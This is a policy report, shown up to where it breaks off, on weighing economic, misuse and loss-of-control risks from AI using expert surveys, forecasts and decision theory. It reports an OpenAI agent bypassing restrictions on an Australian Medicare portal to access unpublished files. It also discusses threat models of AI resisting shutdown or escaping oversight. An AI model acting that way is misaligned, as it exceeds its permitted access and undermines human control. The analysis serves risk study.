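# Weighing Economic, Misuse and Loss-of-Control Risks from AI Together under Uncertainty

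## Three kinds of AI risk and why they compete for effort

This report groups the serious harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause into economic harm, misuse and loss of control. It mostly concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of task. Governments, companies, charities and individual researchers put money and time into reducing these risks. None of them has enough for every risk, and they disagree, often sharply, about which one deserves the most.

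### The three kinds of risk

Economic harm is the loss of jobs, income or bargaining power that AI causes, including growing inequality. A possible early case comes from American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Using these records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they let existing ones go. They found no displacement across the economy as a whole, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and they present the figures as an early description rather than proof that AI is the cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers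 from more than 30 countries, reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses in future, while others expect large falls in employment and wages.

Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks, building weapons or seizing power. In November 2026 Google's security analysts reported that attackers had automated finding and exploiting software flaws, with no human in the loop. The analysts had found an exposed server running a group of AI agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update fixed, wrote an attack and ran it. A person had still built the system and, judging by the victims, was interested in French media, entertainment and education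 sites. The case counts as misuse because of that person's purpose, however little they did after building the system.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Recent incidents that point in this direction fall well short of it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and gained unauthorised access to files, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test. The files included unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual records, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, and the government heard about the intrusion only on 10 September. Nobody had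 intended the intrusion, but it could be stopped. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for this: systems capable enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

The evidence for the three kinds of risk differs. Researchers can study economic harm through payroll records and misuse through investigations of real intrusions, but for severe loss of control they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. Someone who counted only recorded damage would spend almost nothing on severe loss of control, and might get a record of it too late to use. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while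 delay can leave a society exposed.

### Where the boundaries blur

Power concentration, in which a small group, company or state gains lasting dominance through AI, spans more than one kind of risk. It can result from misuse, as when a regime uses AI surveillance to control its population, or from economic change that nobody planned. If a few firms own the AI systems that do most of the work, employees lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, and wealth and political influence may shift to the owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration, along with mass unemployment, as a systemic risk, meaning a harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society without any one actor intending it.

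Other harms also fall into more than one category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of mass unemployment, whose second-order effects are political instability and social breakdown. Misuse can lead to loss of control if someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape oversight, as Bengio and colleagues discuss. Attackers might also corrupt the training of a system whose makers meant well. Grey and Segerie point to a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

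Misuse and economic change can both lead to concentrated power, so an estimate of total harm that includes all three separately may count the same loss twice. Reducing one harm can also reduce another. A government that cushions mass unemployment, for example, also lowers the chance of the unrest that could follow, and that benefit should be included even if the budget doesn't list it.

### Risks that can coincide and models that cannot

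A risk scenario describes how AI could cause serious harm. Several scenarios can come true in the same decade. The three economists first documented the youth employment gap in August 2025, and it was still widening in 2026 when the Medicare intrusion and the automated attacks became known. None of these developments made the others less likely.

A risk model is a set of assumptions about how AI will develop, which makes some scenarios likely and others unlikely. Two risk models conflict when their assumptions cannot both be true. For example, one may assume that AI will stall near its present abilities, and another that it will overtake people at most mental work within a few years. People who argue over priorities are often arguing about risk models, even when they talk only about scenarios.

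The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the models in current policy debate into three broad views. The federation, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, published it in May after workshops with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, funded the work.

People who hold the **mirage** view think AI is overhyped and expect its present limits to last. They compare it with cryptocurrencies, or with earlier waves of AI enthusiasm that ended in disappointment and funding cuts. Most of the harm they fear comes from belief in the technology: investors put money into a bubble, institutions deploy systems that do not work, and fraud spreads. They also worry that politicians focused on distant catastrophes will neglect labour exploitation, bias and bad procurement.

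On the **normal technology** view, AI is a major technology like steam power or electricity, and its effects will arrive over decades as organisations rebuild themselves around it. People who hold this view worry most about harms that arise from how people use AI. Systems that did well in a pilot fail in messy real conditions, and staff trust them too much. Firms and states that adopt AI faster pull ahead of the rest. Misuse is also a high concern, because AI may let people with little skill do things in hacking or biology that once took expertise.

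The **autonomous power** view holds that today's AI systems may lead to systems far more capable than humans, perhaps within years. People who hold this view worry most about loss of control and power concentration. They do not dismiss accidents or criminal misuse, but they consider these less pressing than a system that acquires resources and resists shutdown because doing so helps it achieve almost any goal. They usually compare AI with biological evolution and pandemics, since past machines seem to offer no guide.

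These views do not match the three kinds of risk one to one. Mass job loss is not the top risk in any of them, partly because the federation's subject is global security. It comes closest in the normal technology view, where it appears as a distributional effect of uneven adoption. In the autonomous power view, the automation of technical labour is listed as an opportunity. Someone whose main worry is unemployment could hold either of these two views, but would expect job losses to come at very different speeds depending on which one they held.

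New evidence doesn't settle the matter quickly, because each camp has its own idea of what is acting. The known facts of the Medicare intrusion, for example, fit all three views. People who hold the mirage view can see it as a careless company testing an unreliable product. Those who think of AI as normal technology see a failure of supervision combined with weak security on a government website. Those who believe in autonomous power will notice that the agent got through a barrier to pursue its task.

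Many people hold a mixture, as the Federation of American Scientists itself notes, and a mixture is easy to express in numbers. Suppose someone gives the mirage view 20%, normal technology 50% and autonomous power 30%. These must add up to 100%, provided the person defines the views so that exactly one is right. Suppose also that this person puts the chance of a severe loss of control at zero, 1% and 10% under the respective views. The overall chance is then

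0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.035, or 3.5%.

Suppose the chances of large-scale misuse are 5%, 30% and 40%; the same sum gives 28%. If the person becomes more sceptical and moves 20 points from autonomous power to normal technology, the chance of losing control halves to 1.7%, while the chance of misuse falls only to 26%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a dispute about AI's path can overturn one priority and barely change another.

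### Four terms from decision-making

A household with $1,000 a year to spend on safety can buy fire insurance, fit better locks or build up savings. The **expected loss** from a danger is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $300 a year. A 3% chance each year of a $5,000 burglary gives an expected loss of $150 a year.

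The household should judge each purchase by its **marginal benefit**, the expected loss that the next unit of effort prevents, so fire should not necessarily get twice as much money as burglary. A good lock costing $50 a year might cut the chance of burglary from 3% to 1%, which prevents $100 of expected loss. A second lock at the same price might cut it only from 1% to 0.8%, which prevents $10. The household should buy only the first lock, even though a 1% chance of burglary remains.

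Insurance follows a different logic. The premium might be $400 for $300 of expected loss, because the insurer has its own costs. Many households pay it anyway, since a fire without insurance would ruin them. **Hedging**, which rests on a similar concern, means spreading effort so that the result isn't very bad whichever risk model is right. The household may not know whether it lives in a town where jobs are secure but burglary is common, or one where burglary is rare but the factory is failing. If it spent everything on locks, it would do well in the first town but have no savings to live on in the second. Dividing the money between locks and savings probably won't be the best plan for either town, but it avoids the worst result in both.

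**Ambiguity** is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. Insurers have long records of house fires, but nobody has such a record for the closure of this particular factory, and the household hears only conflicting rumours. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and could be as high as four in six if all the hidden faces have stars. Going by the faces you have seen, you could also answer one in three. The roll is random, but most of the spread between these answers comes from ignorance about the hidden faces, and imagining rolls of the die will not reduce it.

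Lohn argues that this kind of ignorance dominates in AI risk, where groups of forecasters have given probabilities of existential catastrophe that differ by a factor of 250. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that for the most advanced AI, nobody can even list all the relevant events, let alone give each a probability. If so, an expected loss for AI covers only the scenarios someone has thought of.

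### The decision and the people who face it

The problem is how to divide limited money, political effort and attention among several risk scenarios that could each occur, when people disagree about how probable they are and how to rank their harms. One resource cannot always replace another. A minister who spends a parliamentary session on rules for testing AI models may have no time left to reform unemployment insurance, and a larger grant will not lengthen the session. The risks also cannot be considered separately, because some measures against one make another worse.

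A government has the widest range of tools. It can tax, regulate, police and support people who lose their jobs, so it cannot easily treat any of the three risks as someone else's responsibility. But its officials start with different concerns. Economic policymakers may focus on productivity and competitiveness, security officials on military advantage and strategic stability, and specialists in cyber or biological threats on what AI enables attackers to do. A government's ranking of the risks may be little more than the outcome of bargaining between these groups.

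An AI laboratory, here meaning a company that develops the most capable systems, can test its own models, restrict access to them or delay their release. It also knows things about them that outsiders do not. It has much less influence over wages or the welfare system. Bengio and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which competition rewards fast releases while much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company. A laboratory may therefore differ from a government in what it counts as a loss.

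A funder, such as a charitable foundation, usually controls a small part of the total spending and cannot pass laws, but it can specialise. If governments already spend heavily on cybersecurity, the funder can leave that field alone and back work that nobody else supports, whereas a finance ministry could hardly leave unemployment to others. The funder's decision depends heavily on guesses about how others will spend their money.

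A researcher's main resource is their own career, which is hard to split among the three risks. Five years of training in labour economics do little to prepare someone to study how to keep AI agents under human control. A researcher who gives real weight to all three risks may still do best to work on one and leave the others to the rest of the field.

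## How likely the scenarios are and what the estimates are worth

Most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking people, because there are no past cases to count. The answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they define a catastrophe.

### A study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read the other experts' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons, over the five years to September 2030. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

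For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm is catastrophic if more than a million people die, if financial losses exceed $100 billion, or if rights, democracy or privacy suffer comparable harm, such as a worldwide lock-in of authoritarian rule. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the researchers told experts to go by the worst type of harm when several were possible. A 20% chance of catastrophe can therefore mean a 20% chance of losing more than $100 billion without any deaths, though it is debatable whether such a loss belongs on the same level as a million deaths.

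The experts did this for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the study's text states them.

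| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | at least 11% | 11% |

The last row gives only a minimum for business as usual, based on the experts' expectation that every risk would be less severe with mitigation. Of the 24 risks on the full list, 18 reached 10% under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigation: environmental harm and every risk in the table except misalignment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

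These categories only partly match economic harm, misuse and loss of control. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is misuse. "Misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, comes closest to loss of control, but it includes failures that people could still correct. "Dangerous capabilities" refers to abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both of the first two rows.

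For anyone deciding how to divide effort among these risks, the right-hand column may matter more than the left. Misalignment was among the risks that fell furthest with mitigation, and it ended up two points below inequality and unemployment. The experts may have thought that ordinary effort would achieve less against economic harm, but two points is a very small gap when the published intervals are about ten points wide and mostly different people rated the two risks. Saeri and colleagues add that a high number has more room to fall. They also described mitigation in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured a strict international treaty and another voluntary company rules.

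All the experts then saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks about twice as often as that, but almost three-quarters of them left it out of their top three. Some risks ranked very differently by concern and by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, was eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

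Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Their experts work on AI risk but have no proven record as forecasters. Those who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, especially for risks without precedent, such as misalignment and power centralization. The published figures are averages, which a minority of very high answers can pull up. The study also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can suggest where the danger is large but not where the next dollar would prevent the most harm.

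### Other surveys and forecasting panels

Similar disagreement appeared in a survey of prominent researchers in AI safety and governance that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. Of the 135 people they approached, 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. None of the five was job loss. Three involved AI systems with the wrong goals: a single system that takes over the world, many systems that seek influence and then fail disastrously, and systems that pursue easily measured targets while people slowly lose influence. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse.

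The median answers for the five scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied too much to justify treating the scenarios equally. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the scenario in which a single system takes over, a quarter of respondents said 5% or less and another quarter said 20% or more. The median respondent rated their own certainty at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

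The highest median, 20%, went to "other scenarios". Similarly, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong and estimated possible precursors of catastrophe one by one, its members still gave one of their highest probabilities to whatever they had failed to think of. This worried one member, because "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

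Newer surveys cover separate harms and vary the assumed speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. One question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. With rapid progress, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1% and 5%. The same experts expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have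 become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

Rapid progress makes the worst catastrophe five times as likely in the 2050 forecasts, while it raises cybercrime losses by about half. This round of questions did not cover job loss, so these forecasts cannot be used to compare all three kinds of risk.

Without any assumption about speed, the median expert on this panel gave a 2% chance of the catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2050. The median was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same year. The difference comes entirely from the definition of the event. Differences in definition also largely explain why the Delphi figures, which use a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, are so much higher than those from forecasting tournaments that ask about the death of a tenth of humanity.

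For misuse, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those annual rates held for five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 1.5% at the baseline rate and 7.3% at the higher rate.

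AI models now produce forecasts of this kind too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models and tracks biological, cyber and misalignment risks separately. In September, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, three times the human experts' figure for 2050. The 2050 forecasts also varied between models, with 1.5% from Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.5% from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

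Interpreting an expert panel's estimate requires knowing what question the experts answered. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, objected that the panel's first report gave a probability for a rapid-progress scenario, although nobody had asked the experts for one. They had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched reality, and their average answer was 23%. The institute corrected the wording.

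### Why separate probabilities do not add up

Suppose that three risks each have a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the three are related. If they exclude each other, so that one of them happening rules out the others, the chances add up to 30%. If they are independent, each has a 90% chance of not happening, and the chance that at least one happens is

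1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, or 27.1%.

If they always coincide, the chance is just 10%.

AI risks probably fall somewhere between the last two cases, because they share causes. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI advances fast. Each risk has a 28% chance of coming true if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so each risk's overall chance is still 10%. If the risks are independent once the speed of progress is fixed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 22.9%.

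| How the three risks are related | At least one happens | All three happen | At least one happens after someone eliminates one risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| They are independent | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| They share a cause (fast progress) | 22.9% | 0.7% | 17.4% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Compared with independence, a shared cause makes the world more likely to avoid all three catastrophes, but it also makes all three happening together about seven times as likely, which should matter to a government with a single emergency fund. The last column matters to anyone who hopes to reduce the overall danger by solving one problem. Eliminating one risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points if the risks exclude each other, but not at all if they always coincide, although the catastrophe may then be smaller.

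Adding the Delphi study's separate risk probabilities, or combining them as if the risks were independent, would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and adding them would give 180%, which is impossible. The study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), gives the same warning and adds that the categories overlap, so a sum would also count some harms twice.

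The total expected loss does not depend on how the risks are related, as long as nobody counts the same damage twice and one disaster does not make the next one more expensive. If each of the three catastrophes would cost $1 trillion, the total is 3 × 0.10 × $1 trillion = $300 billion in every row of the table. People who rank risks by expected loss alone can therefore often do without the joint probability, but those who want to avoid the very worst outcomes need it, and none of these surveys provides it.

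### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The most thorough criticism of the estimates concerns existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One way is to use past cases, as a car insurer does when it looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Another is to reason from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction through AI has neither a useful reference class nor such a theory. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system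 or lose control of it.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a good track record might support. Narayanan and Kapoor question this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even then their scores barely differ. With the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better.

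Call the second forecaster's minimum ε, here 0.01. Only a share ε of events affects the comparison, and the average difference in score on those events is roughly ε, so the average difference over all events is roughly ε². Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks as 1/√N, so it falls below ε² only when N reaches roughly 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, N must reach roughly 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

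The results of a 2022 forecasting tournament fit their argument. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the experts' estimates are biased upward, since people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it.

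Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because governments owe citizens a justification when they restrict what people may do. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they do not claim that a unique event cannot have a probability. When they republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. Narayanan nevertheless advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and both support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

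Defenders of subjective probability, in a tradition that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treat a probability as a degree of confidence, which shows in the bets a person would accept. It needs no reference class, but a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 10% and no catastrophe at 80% should be willing to sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. A buyer of both pays $90 and is certain to collect $100. On this view, a government that spends nothing on preventing loss of control is still making a bet, because it acts as though the probability were too low to matter, and it may as well state that probability so that others can challenge it.

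That is a good argument for having a numerical estimate, but it does not help in choosing between 3% and 0.03%, because either can be consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this argument and still ask why one person's estimate of 3% should bind citizens.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay raised a stronger objection, asking how anyone can be confident of that if the estimates are worthless. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. Many people will accept that as a political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

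Track records have also improved since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, in support of its dashboard, reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on a standard forecasting test in July 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. It may be impossible to find out whether it carries over to questions about extinction. The thought experiment about the 1% minimum applies to AI forecasters as much as to people, although AI forecasters can make far more forecasts.

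The objection weakens some estimates more than others. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, and forecasts of these losses can soon be checked against reported figures. Forecasts of job loss can be checked in a similar way, but forecasts of loss of control cannot. A ministry that discarded every estimate without a reference class would therefore, in practice, treat the risk of loss of control as zero.

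### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes keeping numerical estimates but giving three numbers instead of one. He divides the evidence into a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance, and the three add up to one. For rolling a star on his half-seen die, which has one star, two blanks and three hidden faces, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

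**Belief** is the strength of the evidence for the event, which is C, or 1/6. **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. That is 1 − N, or 4/6. The gap between the two is the ignorance, I. Lohn obtains an ordinary probability by leaving ignorance out and comparing the two kinds of evidence:

p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

He then discusses a study in which a group of forecasters worried about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. An estimate of 0.25 can reflect very different states of knowledge.

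| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

An expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and thinks that whether catastrophe happens is a matter of chance, with a probability of 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence. The little they have points three to one against catastrophe, and they can rule out almost nothing. A minister who hears "25%" from both would not know that further research is pointless in the first case but might change the estimate a lot in the second.

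The last two rows show that the worried group and the sceptics could have the same Belief in catastrophe while their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. Lohn does not claim that the two groups thought this way. The worried forecasters pointed out that more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics pointed out that sweeping change tends to be slow. These arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

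Lohn chooses to convert each triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which leaves out ignorance. Another common convention splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes and would give the second triplet a probability of 0.499. The two triplets he uses to make his point yield the same probability only under his rule.

Combining experts makes the results even more sensitive. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they have independent evidence. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 0.32 with a Plausibility of 1. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, their agreement on its absence is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and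 scales up what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 but Plausibility is 0.32. The same two statements can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts who guess at the strength of evidence are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He recommends the method mainly because it makes clear what people mean.

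He advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers can show whether two advisers disagree about facts or about how much anyone knows, and where research could narrow the gap. Sometimes they are enough for a decision. In an invented example, a wave of unemployment would cost $1 trillion, its Belief is 0.3 and its Plausibility is 0.5, and a $20 billion programme would prevent it. If Belief and Plausibility are treated as lower and upper limits on the probability, the expected loss is between $300 billion and $500 billion, so the programme is worth its price even at the lower figure.

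Suppose that a loss of control would also cost $1 trillion and that another $20 billion programme would prevent it, but that Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility 0.997. The expected loss lies between $1 billion and $997 billion. At the lower end, the programme costs $19 billion more than the expected loss it prevents. At the upper end, it is a better buy than the programme against unemployment. A minister who always uses the upper end will pay to prevent any disaster that nobody has yet ruled out, while one who always uses the lower end will wait for evidence that may arrive too late. To choose between these approaches, ministers need a rule for deciding without an agreed probability.

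## Comparing lost jobs, attacks and loss of control on one scale

Calculating an expected loss requires the size of the harm as well as its probability, but the three kinds of harm are measured in different units. Economists count jobs and wages, investigators count intrusions and stolen money, and people who worry about loss of control mostly estimate possible future deaths. The usual way to compare these harms is to convert them all into dollars.

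### What researchers have measured

The data on economic harm are the best available for any of the three risks, but they conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the 19% employment gap among young Americans combines losses in some occupations with growth in others. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Most of the losses were in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

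Critics of the first version, including economists at Google, blamed interest rates for the gap (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But they concede that part of the gap opened before people widely used generative AI, and that it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys.

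France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied hiring in France. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Fewer young people also left permanent jobs in the exposed occupations, which meant fewer employees to replace. The researchers found no significant difference in total employment between about 600 firms that use AI intensively and several thousand others, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). They do not claim that AI caused the fall in hiring, and their data on how intensively firms used AI cover only early 2026, long after the gap had opened.

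Statistics Canada found almost the reverse pattern. Its economists compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada, by contrast, found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, but that change dates from after 2019 and may have begun before ChatGPT.

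These results conflict less than they seem to, because the American study counts employees, the French one counts new contracts, and the Canadian one covers a wider age group that includes teenagers. None of them isolates the effect of AI. The French Treasury's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

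The evidence on misuse and loss of control consists of individual cases and a few totals. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses in 2025, but that figure includes crimes committed without AI. The automated attacks that Google's analysts uncovered in November show what attackers can now do, but are of little help in estimating how much damage such attacks do in a year. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal probably did little direct damage. People worry about the incident because a more capable agent might do the same thing somewhere more important.

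Estimates of lost jobs and of loss of control can be wrong in different ways, because the first harm is being measured and the second is a forecast. People broadly agree that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind, but they disagree about whether AI is the cause. Loss of control is caused by AI by definition, so the dispute there is about whether it will happen at all. New payroll data can narrow the dispute about jobs every month, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of how likely one is with more capable systems.

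Money spent next year also cannot prevent harm that has already happened, so a ministry that wants to act on the employment gap must forecast how it will develop. The measurements are only a starting point for that forecast. Genre and Parpais analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies and found that French firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. That is a forecast too, though it comes from people who will make many of the hiring decisions.

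### Putting a price on the risk of death

Economists price small risks of death with the **value of a statistical life**, which they infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for a small change in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, though this does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. US agencies use about the same figure when they decide on safety rules.

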